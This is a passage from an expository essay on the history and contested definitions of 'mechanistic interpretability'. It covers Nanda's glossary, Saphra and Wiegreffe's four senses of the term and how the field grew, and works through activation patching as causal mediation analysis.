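and its counterpart for the sine. It then scores each candidate answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct sum. One value of *k* would not separate the answers well, since the best wrong candidate would score about 0.998. The network uses five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. The five waves all peak together only at the right answer.

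Three results supported this explanation. The matrix that turns the perceptron's activations into scores was almost exactly a combination of sines and cosines at those five frequencies, with an error below 0.55% of its size. A formula using only the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. On this task, a readable formula could therefore replace the original without worsening performance, which is the standard Gabriel Goh had set in 2019.

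Nanda and colleagues also used this account to study how the network learned. They removed the five frequencies, or everything except them, at successive points in training. The network had been building the trigonometric mechanism gradually, well before its performance jumped, though this progress was not visible in the accuracy curve. The jump came as training cleared away what the network had memorised.

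They claimed to have "fully" reverse engineered the algorithm, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes modular addition that way. But the claim holds only for networks trained in a particular way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites later research in which networks trained with different settings learned qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums.

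### What the definition leaves open

The definitions in these papers all require a result that people can read, usually an algorithm, but none specifies how to get one. Elhage and colleagues worked mostly from weights, and Wang and colleagues mostly by replacing activations. Nanda and colleagues read the weights first, then used interventions to confirm their findings. The comparison with software doesn't favour any of these methods, since programmers who reverse engineer a binary both study its instructions and watch it run. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the broad technical sense of the term partly to the lack of a specified method.

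Whether mechanistic interpretability requires interventions is a harder question, because claiming to have found a network's algorithm is already making a causal claim. Wang and colleagues came closest to requiring a test when they used the word "verify". But Olsson and colleagues counted correlational evidence from large models as part of the same project, and hoped it would become normal to report such evidence before it was conclusive.

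Whether an algorithm looks readable can depend on how researchers describe the activations. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use all frequencies at once, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* attributes this result to the choice of mathematical tool. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, and their product is 3⁵, which is 5. An analysis using frequencies suited to multiplication showed that the network relied on only a few of them, as networks trained on addition do, and that it was adding the exponents. This supports Olah's view that everything depends on finding the right variables. It also means that a failure to find a readable algorithm may only show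 that researchers looked for the wrong variables.

The definition is vaguest about how complete an explanation must be. In February 2023 Olah noted in an update to the 2021 paper that Wang and colleagues had analysed their circuit only on a narrow set of inputs. Nanda and colleagues could check theirs on every possible input only because there were so few. Olah had written in his essay that small networks with simple inputs avoid the problem that makes interpretability hard, so near-complete success on a small network is weak evidence that the same approach will work on a large language model.

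## Neel Nanda's glossary and the spread of the term

In December 2022, Neel Nanda published *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, a free online document. The field's terms were then scattered across papers, most of which were not meant to introduce the whole subject, and he hoped the glossary would become the canonical source for them. Newcomers could read it from the beginning as an overview of the field or look up single terms.

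Nanda kept Anthropic's definition of mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering, along with its comparison of a neural network to a program binary. But newcomers also needed to know how the field differed from the rest of interpretability, which the definition did little to explain.

### Where Nanda drew the line

Mechanistic interpretability was easiest to distinguish from black-box interpretability, which explains how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. Nanda classed saliency maps as black-box. Distinguishing it from white-box interpretability, the study of activations and weights in general, was harder, and he granted that his own field was arguably part of it. He thought people in his field more often try to fully understand a particular model and task, though he called this description fuzzy and far from universal. He also mentioned explainable AI, where researchers may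 value an explanation that helps users even if it does not match the model's computation, and "BERTology", the study of Google's language model BERT.

Nanda concluded that mechanistic interpretability "mostly feels distinct to me". He thought the difference lay in its culture, its research taste (which results and directions people find exciting) and the kinds of evidence people care about most. He said he was trying to articulate "vibes" and warned readers that he was biased.

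Saphra and Wiegreffe cite this passage as an example of avoiding a strict technical definition. That is a little unfair, since Nanda had given one near the top of the document. He used it to explain the field's purpose, but relied on culture to decide which research belonged to the field.

The standard of evidence is the easiest of his three marks to check. In his entry on the Mary and John circuit, Nanda called reverse engineering the weights the gold standard, but expected it to be too laborious for large models. He rated interventions on activations as slightly less rigorous and much easier to scale. In that case, he explained, the interventions showed that certain heads send a signal that steers the name movers away from "John", but not what the signal represents. He also took up the objection that researchers in his field study toy problems because those are easy to interpret, like someone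 searching for lost keys under a streetlight. He thought this was fairly legitimate, and listed what had made the Mary and John task unusually easy, such as templates that could produce endless examples and a single wrong name to compare with the right one.

These standards are demanding, but they don't separate mechanistic interpretability from the older tradition. Giulianelli and colleagues intervened on activations in 2018, and Vig and colleagues did so in 2020.

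The boundary looks odder in Nanda's two lists of techniques. He put activation patching under "Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques" and credited it to the paper that introduced ROME, a method for editing a fact in a language model, for example so that it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". He put ROME itself under "Non-MI Techniques". Saphra and Wiegreffe call such classifications incongruent because the ROME paper uses activation patching for its editing.

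The ROME paper first uses causal tracing to search for the place where the model stores a fact, then changes the fact there. Nanda listed causal tracing separately as mechanistic and only the edit as non-mechanistic. This is partly defensible as a distinction of purpose, because causal tracing is a way of understanding a model and editing is a way of controlling it.

That defence doesn't cover probing, which Nanda also listed as non-mechanistic. His mechanistic list includes a technique that collects the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron and looks for a pattern in them. He called it "very simple and dumb" and its evidence weak, and noted a criticism that different collections of text suggest different patterns for the same neuron. Like probing, it yields only a correlation. He most likely listed the two separately because Olah's team had long studied neurons that way, while probing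 was a staple of NLP interpretability. If so, Nanda was sorting techniques by the narrow cultural sense of the term. But he described the non-mechanistic techniques as "less central" and outside his main expertise, so some of the sorting may only reflect what he knew best.

The exclusion of saliency methods did not last. Nanda's second list included integrated gradients, which uses gradients to attribute a model's output to its inputs. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that mechanistic interpretability researchers soon began using such methods again, and one of their examples is a 2023 post by Nanda.

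### Forums, software and grants

In February, Filan (2023) introduced Nanda to podcast listeners as someone "producing resources to help build the field". Nanda had done a research internship with Filan before joining Anthropic, and Filan had written about "mechanistic transparency" in 2018. By 2023, the people who had used the phrases "mechanistic transparency" and "mechanistic interpretability" were part of one small network.

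According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 members of that network shared most of their research outside academic journals, on blogs, in Discord and Slack groups, at invitation-only workshops, and on two forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a discussion site whose users have long been interested in the risks of AI. The AI Alignment Forum, where Nanda posted a link to *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer*, is a related site for research on making AI safe. Many NLP researchers did not know that this community existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that its members may have assumed NLP researchers were absent from the forums because they weren't interested.

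Newcomers could get a good deal of help. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity concerned with threats to humanity's survival, supported MATS, a training programme that began in 2021. Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute paid for research or doctoral study. At many elite universities, student societies discussed existential risk and interpretability over free meals.

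Nanda's TransformerLens library lets users read and edit the activations of models like GPT-2. Many of the glossary's entries on techniques link to example code for the library, so a reader could try activation patching soon after reading about it. He also released a set of small models for people to practise on, and recorded a walkthrough of the Mary and John paper with its authors. Throughout the glossary he pointed out open questions he hoped readers would investigate, such as why GPT-2 has backup name movers.

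People who learned the skills from these reading lists also learned a shorter history of the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite guides that start their review of language models in 2021 or 2022, including Nanda's annotated list of favourite papers and an interview with him. Bereska and Gavves (2024) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that the most accessible introductions were still blog posts and lists. Of the seven they cited, Nanda wrote three and Olah wrote or led another three. The glossary was less insular, since Nanda recommended surveys of BERTology and probing, but readers had to follow those links to learn that the older work covered much of the same ground.

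### Publishing, and the argument against it

Saphra and Wiegreffe report that some people in the community wanted to keep research out of journals because they thought publication would advance dangerous AI capabilities. Anyone who learns how a model does something may also learn how to make it do it better. The work on induction heads shows how this could happen, since Olsson and colleagues gave one-layer models in-context learning by changing their architecture. Those models were tiny, and Saphra and Wiegreffe cite no case in which a finding from the field made a dangerous system possible. But many of these researchers had taken up interpretability because they feared powerful AI, so they would have seen even a small acceleration as harmful.

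Others urged more contact with academics. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote a 2023 post on the subject, "Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?" Chan had co-authored the grokking paper, so he had no general objection to publishing.

That paper and the Mary and John paper both appeared at ICLR 2023, a leading machine learning conference. In Saphra and Wiegreffe's timeline, they are the first self-described mechanistic interpretability work at an academic conference. Nanda wrote on social media that he was refining the grokking work "to better fit academic interests and language", and hoped it would bring academics to the subject. MIT hosted an invitation-only meeting that year, with some established NLP interpretability researchers among the speakers. In 2024 the field got its first workshop at ICML, and researchers in New England started a separate workshop series.

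The community had moved into academia but stayed mostly outside NLP. Belinkov publicly invited its members to submit to NLP conferences, and BlackboxNLP invited some of them to a 2023 panel on the divide. They still preferred general machine learning conferences and new workshops, as Nanda conceded on that panel. One practical deterrent was ACL's policy on preprints, the drafts that researchers post online before review. ACL has since relaxed that policy.

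### Counting the papers

No single count of the term's use covers the whole period, and the available counts measure different things. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) used keyword searches of academic databases such as Scopus and found 3 publications containing "mechanistic interpretability" for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. These figures understate activity in the field because such databases miss the forum posts where much of the early research appeared. They do fit the account that the term entered academic publishing around 2023.

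*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts papers by topic at three venues and finds 100 on mechanistic interpretability in 2025, a 3.7-fold increase. If that compares 2025 with 2024, the earlier figure was about 27. This is close to the 23 from the keyword search, but the agreement may be a coincidence, since the keyword search counts papers containing a phrase and the study counts papers on a subject. No full-year count exists yet for 2026. The study projects 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027, which would require fairly fast growth to continue.

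Both counts show rapid growth from a small base, though neither is adjusted for the growth of machine learning publishing as a whole. *Unboxing the Black Box* still described interest in the subject as limited compared with other work on explaining AI, because taking a model apart in such detail takes so much expertise and effort.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a joint agenda, also indicates how far the field had spread. Its contributors came from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, non-profits such as Apollo Research and FAR AI, and universities including Harvard and MIT. Nanda was by then at Google DeepMind, and another contributor listed MATS as his affiliation.

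### Press and companies

Outside research, the term's meaning loosened as its audience grew. In his July 2024 talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda still explained the field by analogy to a compiled binary, and said its core hypothesis was that models learn algorithms people can understand. In 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten, which has a large following among people interested in AI risk, published a guide for general readers, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Its opening line describes the field as the science of "reading an AI's mind". The guide uses the term in its broad technical sense, and the first technique it lists is the linear probe, which Nanda had classed as non-mechanistic.

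The interviewer Robert Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, spoke of "enormous hype" around a project that had a handful of researchers five years earlier. IntuitionLabs, a technology firm that was promoting the subject, reported in February 2026 that MIT Technology Review had put the field among its ten breakthrough technologies of the year.

In an essay on interpretability, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei described companies' commercial reasons for interest in it. Some customers cannot use AI systems for high-stakes work because nobody can put firm limits on the systems' errors, and the law requires mortgage lending decisions to be explainable. The AI company Goodfire announced that it had raised $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, to design models with interpretability. The announcement's headline left out the word "mechanistic", so the investment is better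 evidence of demand for the research than of the term's spread.

### Results or institutions

One explanation for the growth is that the results were good. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that induction heads excited the NLP researchers too, because earlier work had described predictable heads one at a time and the new work showed a pair working together. In 2023 Anthropic reported a method for splitting a small model's activations into features that people could often name, and many groups followed it up. Astral Codex Ten's guide treats this result as the field's first big breakthrough and says that the field then received tens of millions of dollars.

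The same guide then describes a disappointment in 2024 and 2025, when different teams got different features from the same model and the features turned out to be vaguer than they had seemed. Yet *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* reports that the number of papers more than tripled in 2025. This counts only somewhat against the idea that results drove the growth, because research takes time to reach a conference, and students who joined in the excitement of 2023 would have been publishing in about 2025.

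The case for institutions rests on a comparison with NLP interpretability, which had made similar findings earlier, partly with the same methods, but lacked a dedicated training programme and a group of donors who thought the subject might help prevent a catastrophe. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newer community with much of the recent growth in interpretability research. The comparison is complicated by the fact that language models became famous between 2020 and 2023, and the newcomers this attracted would have gone to whichever group was recruiting. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* treats the growing prominence of the models as the main cause, arguing that the pressure to understand models increases as they become more consequential.

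Fame and good results can explain why more people study the insides of models, but not why they call the work mechanistic interpretability. Institutions explain the name better. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many NLP researchers took up the label to show that they were part of the newer conversation. They could rename existing work without any new result. *Unboxing the Black Box* offers a little support for this in its searches. The near-synonym "mechanistic interpretation", which had no forum, course or grant programme attached to it, returned one publication for 2020 and only five for 2024 when paired with "machine learning". These numbers are tiny, though, and the search was narrower.

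The term eventually spread beyond the circle that had promoted it. In 2024 Nanda said that many people who described their work with it did not seem to identify with effective altruism at all, and that he was happy about this.

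## The 2024 paper "Mechanistic?" and its four meanings

By 2024, even experienced interpretability researchers were asking what made some of their field's work "mechanistic". Jacob Andreas, who studies language models at MIT, posted that the label seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network". Michael Hanna spent several slides of a conference tutorial on the question. In "Mechanistic?", published that November at BlackboxNLP, Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the word has four meanings because the people who study language models had formed two separate communities.

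### How the meaning changed

"Mechanistic?" starts with the narrow technical sense, in which a mechanism is a function that turns causes into effects. In a neural network, let *x* be the input, *h* the activations at some intermediate point, and *y* the output. The network computes *h* = *f*(*x*) and then *y* = *g*(*h*). Research is mechanistic in this sense if it discovers mechanisms that explain at least part of how the network gets from *x* to *y*, and explains them in terms of *h*.

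Changing *x* and recording *y* does not meet this definition, because it doesn't examine *h*. Describing patterns in *h*, or noting which inputs go with which activations, doesn't meet it either, because neither shows that *h* affects *y*.

Saphra and Wiegreffe support the emphasis on causes with research in psychology finding that people prefer explanations that describe the mechanism behind an event. A full list of causes would be uselessly long, so people usually mention the ones closest to the event. Researchers who study networks can intervene anywhere, so they aren't limited to the closest causes. They can instead simplify by causal abstraction, which means finding a smaller causal model that faithfully stands in for the network. Some researchers want to reserve the term for explanations of the complete path from input to output. Few had accepted this restriction by 2024, partly because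 it would exclude most early work in the field, including work on induction heads.

The broad technical sense grew out of Anthropic's comparison with reverse engineering, which did not specify methods. The first mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML, in 2024, still defined the field as reverse engineering, "often by examining the weights and activations". Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that many recent papers call any inspection of a model's internals mechanistic, and that current work rarely mentions causality. They think this drift may have been inevitable, since nobody can reverse engineer a network without looking inside it.

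Saphra and Wiegreffe call the next step a historical accident. Circuits research was new in computer vision, but when it moved to language models in 2021, NLP researchers were already pursuing similar goals. Some of the ideas were also familiar. In 2013, the tool word2vec had popularised arithmetic on vectors that represent words, and Saphra and Wiegreffe see its influence in later attempts to steer language models by adding vectors to their activations.

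Methods therefore no longer separated the newcomers from the people already there. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the real differences were social and lay in the newcomers' backgrounds, forums and worries about AI. The label came to describe who had written a paper, whatever its methods or aims. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider this narrow cultural sense less inevitable than the earlier drift.

The older community then adopted the label too. "Mechanistic?" attributes this to students who need advisors, funders who need grant recipients, and free pizza. The label's spread produced the broad cultural sense, which covers everyone who does interpretability research. The paper warns that the shared name can make the field look united while each side continues to repeat the other's research. It also says some of the funding could disappear if people concerned about catastrophic AI risk turn away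 from the subject.

"Mechanistic?" presents the four senses as a history, but the later ones did not replace the earlier ones, and a reader in 2024 could have come across all four. The cultural senses describe how people use the term. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that most explicit definitions still draw on the technical meaning, but that few researchers hold to a strict version of it. Both can be true if people define the term by method and then apply it according to whose work they know. In the slides for their talk, under the heading "We are all mechanistic now", they stated that researchers "can still be precise about technical methods".

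An appendix to "Mechanistic?" compares the word with others that interpretability researchers have argued over. One is "illusion", which Makelov and colleagues used for cases where changing a set of activations affects the output, but only because the intervention activates a normally unimportant part of the model. Wu and colleagues replied that such effects result naturally from how the model represents information, and may help explain those representations. The two groups disagreed about what an experiment had shown, so they could debate it in papers. Saphra and Wiegreffe think these disputes usually get settled in venues that both sides share, but "mechanistic" spread without such a discussion because it marked membership of a group.

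### Six works under the four senses

The differences between the senses are easier to see in particular cases. Three of the works below have already come up: induction heads, the 2020 study of gender bias by Vig and colleagues, and ROME, the method for editing facts. The other three are:

- a linear probe for truth, which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement is true
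- the features found by sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's activations into parts that people can often name
- behavioural test suites such as CheckList, by Ribeiro and colleagues, which gives NLP models short inputs that each test a single ability, such as handling negation

Saphra and Wiegreffe discuss all six but explicitly classify only some of them. The other verdicts here apply their definitions.

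| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gender bias (Vig and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| ROME | Yes, for locating the fact | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Linear probe for truth | Not by itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Not by themselves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Behavioural test suites | No | No | No | Yes, if testing counts as interpretability |

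Saphra and Wiegreffe give induction heads as their example of the narrow technical sense. But a reader who applied that sense strictly would accept only what Olsson and colleagues showed for small models, where their evidence was causal.

The study by Vig and colleagues qualifies because the definition requires only "all or some part" of the path from input to output, and the heads they found are part of it.

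ROME is hard to classify under two of the senses. Its search for where a model stores a fact is causal research on internals, but its edit could succeed without anyone understanding how the model retrieves the fact. Its place in the narrow cultural sense is unclear because the team was mixed. Belinkov came from NLP, while David Bau later helped run the New England workshop series on mechanistic interpretability. Nanda listed the method as non-mechanistic, but Wang and colleagues cited the ROME paper as an example of what mechanistic interpretability is for.

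How the truth probe is classified depends on whether one is classifying the method or the paper. A linear probe uses the model's activations *h* to compute a probability σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probability is high for true statements and low for false ones. This finds a direction *w* in the activations that correlates with truth, but, as with any probe, the model may not use it.

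Saphra and Wiegreffe say that newer probes inherit a lack of causal grounding, and they name Marks and Tegmark's study as an example. That is fair to the probe but less fair to the study, which also used activation patching to locate where the language model LLaMA-2 represents truth, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report in *Unboxing the Black Box*. Saphra and Wiegreffe also count the study as research from the mechanistic interpretability community. But Giulianelli and colleagues had already combined probes with interventions in 2018, and their work counts as NLP interpretability, so the general approach doesn't explain the different labels.

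Sparse autoencoders raise the same causal problem with more elaborate mathematics. An autoencoder approximates the activations as

*h* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *fᵢ dᵢ*

where each *dᵢ* is a fixed direction and each *fᵢ* measures how strongly that feature is present. Training reduces the error of the approximation while keeping most of the *fᵢ* at zero, so that a few features account for each input. In this standard form, nothing in the training looks at *y*. A feature might be present whenever the text mentions a bridge and still have no effect on what the model writes next. Saphra and Wiegreffe therefore treat the autoencoder as a probe trained without labels, and note that confirming its features by intervention is expensive. They also point out that NLP researchers had been using sparse representations since at least 2018, years before Anthropic's results.

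The study of gender bias meets the causal definition but comes from outside the community, while the work on sparse features comes from inside it and needs further experiments to meet the definition. A careless choice of definition could explain either mismatch alone, but together they are decent evidence that people don't consistently apply the label "mechanistic" according to method.

Test suites are the only entry that doesn't fit the broad technical sense. Whether they fit the broad cultural sense depends on where interpretability ends. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) counts as interpretability any work that aims at a deeper understanding of the "behavior or inner workings" of NLP models, which would include many behavioural studies. Read literally, the narrow cultural sense would make a test suite mechanistic whenever someone from the mechanistic interpretability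 community wrote it. But people probably expect at least some interest in a model's internals, which suggests that the cultural sense still includes a technical condition.

### How strong the evidence is

Saphra and Wiegreffe classified papers by community based on their lead authors. In a footnote, they explain that lead authors count as part of the mechanistic interpretability community if they entered the field through it or through the related AI alignment community, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Lead authors count as part of the NLP interpretability community if they have close ties to that group within the ACL.

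Sorting by background makes sense for a claim about background. But the sorting depends on Saphra and Wiegreffe's own knowledge of people's backgrounds, and they don't publish a list that others could check. Mixed teams are also hard to sort, and ROME is not the only case. "Mechanistic?" cites six papers from 2023 and 2024 as examples of the mechanistic interpretability community's interest in circuits, and Belinkov co-wrote two of them. Their rule may explain this, since he wasn't the lead author, but the boundary was already unclear by then.

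According to the same footnote, most of the papers that "Mechanistic?" counts as mechanistic interpretability either use the label or appeared at venues devoted to it. If the label or venue helped decide which community a paper belonged to, the match between label and community partly results from how the papers were sorted.

"Mechanistic?" cites sixteen social media posts, which are a reasonable source for Olah's motives and for how some NLP researchers reacted to the newcomers. Most of the evidence for that reaction comes from six researchers' complaints that earlier work was neglected. These complaints show that several well-placed people were frustrated, but not how many others agreed.

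The evidence for the last step, in which the older community adopted the label, is weaker. Saphra and Wiegreffe's only source for the claim that many did so to join the newer conversation is the 2024 post in which Nanda welcomed the term's spread beyond effective altruism. He could have meant NLP researchers, physicists or new students, and he said nothing about their motives. The post doesn't establish the claim, though it is plausible given the money and attention available.

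Saphra and Wiegreffe also say that the newer community accounts for much of the current growth in interpretability research, citing a survey of the literature published in 2023. Figures from Mosbach and colleagues show that the older community was growing quickly too. At the two main NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP, the number of interpretability and analysis papers rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track that existed throughout that period. Most mechanistic interpretability research was still appearing elsewhere at the time. The figures can't show which community grew faster, because they leave out the forums and the general machine learning conferences.

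The period is also short, and Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that their history depends on events barely two years before they wrote. The split between two groups from about 2021 to 2024 might be a lasting feature of the field, or it might only reflect the time they took to find each other's papers.

A more basic objection is that the cultural difference may be partly technical. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves report that NLP interpretability researchers more often use linguistics and automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines. The newer community has been more interested in circuits and in how models change during training. If so, a paper's community is a clue to its likely contents, and the narrow cultural sense isn't purely about social networks. But they describe these as differences of emphasis, with both groups working on most of the topics, so the objection weakens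 their claim but doesn't refute it.

### What a count could add

In their talk, Saphra and Wiegreffe asked listeners to raise their hands if they identified with the NLP interpretability community, and then if they identified with the mechanistic one. The slides don't give the results, and a BlackboxNLP audience would have been a lopsided sample anyway. A survey could test the four senses more directly. Some researchers could read short descriptions of studies like the six above, without author names, and say which they would call mechanistic. Others could do the same with the names attached. If the answers differed, that would be good evidence for the narrow cultural sense.

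A citation study could use records of where researchers published before 2021, instead of personal knowledge, to assign them to a community. It could separately code each paper for whether it examines a model's internals and whether it intervenes on them. It could then test whether, among papers that use the same method, an author's community predicts use of the label "mechanistic". If the term has spread to everyone, that link should have weakened after 2023.

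Nobody seems to have run either study. The closest is by Mosbach and colleagues, who built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, starting from those published at ACL and EMNLP between 2018 and 2023. In the spring of 2024 they also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subject, and 133 of the 138 respondents thought the work was important. Mosbach and colleagues studied how interpretability affects the rest of NLP and did not compare the two communities. They also left out BlackboxNLP, the machine learning conferences and the forums, which such a comparison would most need to include.

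It does contain some indirect evidence. Respondents from NLP named some forum and blog posts among the work that had influenced them, so by 2024 some NLP researchers were reading the newer community's work. When Mosbach and colleagues list what their citation graph misses, they describe articles on LessWrong and Anthropic's blog as work on "mechanistic interpretability", but call their own subject "interpretability and analysis". This is close to the narrow cultural usage, though the paper has a different purpose. They also urge their colleagues to replace correlational evidence with rigorous methods, such as causal ones, so NLP researchers could evidently want causal explanations without calling them mechanistic.

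A citation study would also need a baseline for how rarely any two fields cite each other. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026, covering 2015 to 2024) finds that papers in NLP, machine learning and computer vision cite their own field 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would if they spread their citations evenly, and that NLP is comparatively isolated from the other two. The newer interpretability community preferred machine learning conferences, so we would expect some neglect even without a cultural difference between the two sides. Only neglect beyond that level would support Saphra and Wiegreffe's account.

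The data are becoming easier to get. For *Mechanist* (2026), an AI system for research on how models work, the developers built a database of about 13,000 interpretability papers and research blogs, classified by what they study, how and why. Three people checked 100 random entries and found more than 90% of them accurate. Someone would still have to add the researchers' backgrounds, but because the database includes blogs, it avoids the main gap in the earlier study.

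### Researchers who kept a technical definition

Many people have since cited "Mechanistic?" as an account of the field's history, not always accurately. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka retell the clash of the two communities but describe NLP interpretability as emerging alongside mechanistic interpretability, in response to transformers. In Saphra and Wiegreffe's history, NLP interpretability came first. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also cite them for the claim that both communities share the goal of AI safety. Saphra and Wiegreffe instead name social responsibility, curiosity and better tools as the shared motives, and associate fear of catastrophe mainly with the newer group.

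Kowalska and Kwaśnicka disagree with Saphra and Wiegreffe on one substantial point. They write that academia has not broadly adopted the word "mechanistic" and that many researchers on related topics may not know the term, which conflicts with "we are all mechanistic now". The two pairs were probably looking at different people. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe researchers who study the insides of language models, while Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched databases covering all of explainable AI, including its medical uses. The broad cultural sense may apply only within the first group. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define mechanistic interpretability by its aim, which is to study a network's inner computations and translate them into algorithms that people can understand.

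Others have proposed more demanding definitions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that the field produces explanations that meet four conditions, which their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), spells out:

- Model-level: the explanation concerns the network itself, and not, for example, the procedure that picks words from its scores.
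- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the model.
- Causal-mechanistic: it gives a continuous, step-by-step chain of causes, where a correlation or a general law would not be enough.
- Falsifiable: it makes predictions that tests could contradict.

A test suite fails these conditions, and a probe that nobody has followed up with an intervention fails the third. The conditions apply regardless of who did the research. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are proposing what should count as a valid explanation, while Saphra and Wiegreffe describe what people call mechanistic. A survey showing that everyone used the term loosely would therefore not refute Ayonrinde and Jaburi's proposal.

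Saphra was one of many researchers who wrote the 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez et al.), which defines the term technically. The survey cites "Mechanistic?" as evidence that people use the term inconsistently, then requires mechanistic analysis to engage with a model's internals and to use interventions to support causal claims. By this standard, a probe counts as mechanistic research only when researchers use the direction it finds to intervene. The survey also treats work from as early as 1986 as part of the field's history, which would make little sense if the term meant only a community that formed decades later.

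Their survey still covers many purely descriptive methods in depth, for the good reason that these often supply the targets for interventions. Other reviewers do not require causal testing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of research since 2018, includes circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors, and excludes methods that only alter a model's inputs. Under these criteria, a sparse autoencoder qualifies whether or not anyone has tested what its features do, and regardless of the background of the people who trained it.

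## Activation patching and the charge of renaming causal analysis

Much of the causal evidence in mechanistic interpretability comes from running a network on two inputs, copying an activation from one run into the other, and measuring how the output changes. Since 2020 researchers have called this procedure causal mediation analysis, interchange intervention, causal tracing and activation patching. Critics complain that the field gives new names to old ideas, and this procedure is a good test of that complaint because readers can compare the formulas behind the names.

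### One swap, worked through

Suppose a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Before it produces probabilities, the model gives every possible next word a number called a logit. Let the score be the logit for "Mary", the correct answer, minus the logit for "John". In this invented example, the score is 3.0 on the clean prompt. In the altered prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the model leans towards "John" and the score is −1.0.

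The researcher runs the altered prompt again, but replaces the output of one attention head with the output it had on the clean prompt. The score rises to 2.0. The head has therefore restored this share of the difference:

(2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 75%

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale their results in the same way. A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the model's performance.

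In mediation analysis, the 4.0 is called the total effect, the difference made by giving the model the clean prompt instead of the altered one. The 3.0 is called the indirect effect, the difference made by keeping the altered prompt and changing only the head. In the drug example, the indirect effect is the effect on patients who never took the drug but took as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take. The 75% is the indirect effect divided by the total effect.

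The direct effect has to be measured in a separate run, because it isn't necessarily the other 25%. The researcher gives the model the clean prompt, holds the head at its altered value, and compares the score with the −1.0 of the altered run. If the score is 0.0, the direct effect is 1.0, and the direct and indirect effects add up to 4.0. But Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over when others fail. With such a backup, the score might drop only to 2.5, so the direct effect would be 3.5 and the two effects would add up to 6.5, more than the total effect.

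In that case the head seems to matter a great deal when the researcher restores it but very little when the researcher disrupts it, because disrupting it removes only 0.5 of the 4.0, or 12.5%. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the two directions are not symmetric. Copying a clean activation into the altered run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying an altered activation into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary.

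### Mediation analysis and interchange interventions

Vig and colleagues took their definitions of total and indirect effects from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who set them out in 2001. Their score was the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. For "The nurse said that", this ratio of "he" to "she" was about 0.14, and for "The man said that" it was about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The indirect effect is calculated the same way, but with the ratio from the patched run instead of 13.1.

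This looks different from the calculation with Mary and John, but the difference disappears when one effect is divided by the other. Call the starting ratio *s*, the ratio after the change of word *e*, and the patched ratio *p*. For a single sentence, the indirect effect over the total effect is

(*p*/*s* − 1) / (*e*/*s* − 1) = (*p* − *s*) / (*e* − *s*)

which is the same fraction as before. Vig and colleagues copied activations from the "man" run into the "nurse" run, and neither pronoun was the right answer. The arithmetic does not depend on which sentence counts as clean.

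The researchers swapped neuron activations at the profession word as well as attention weights. For the neurons, they used 2,873 sentences built from 17 templates and 169 professions. In GPT-2 small, the average total effect on these sentences was about 112, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training. A tiny fraction of the neurons, mostly in the earliest layers, had as much effect as all of them together. The direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised the researchers because the model is nonlinear.

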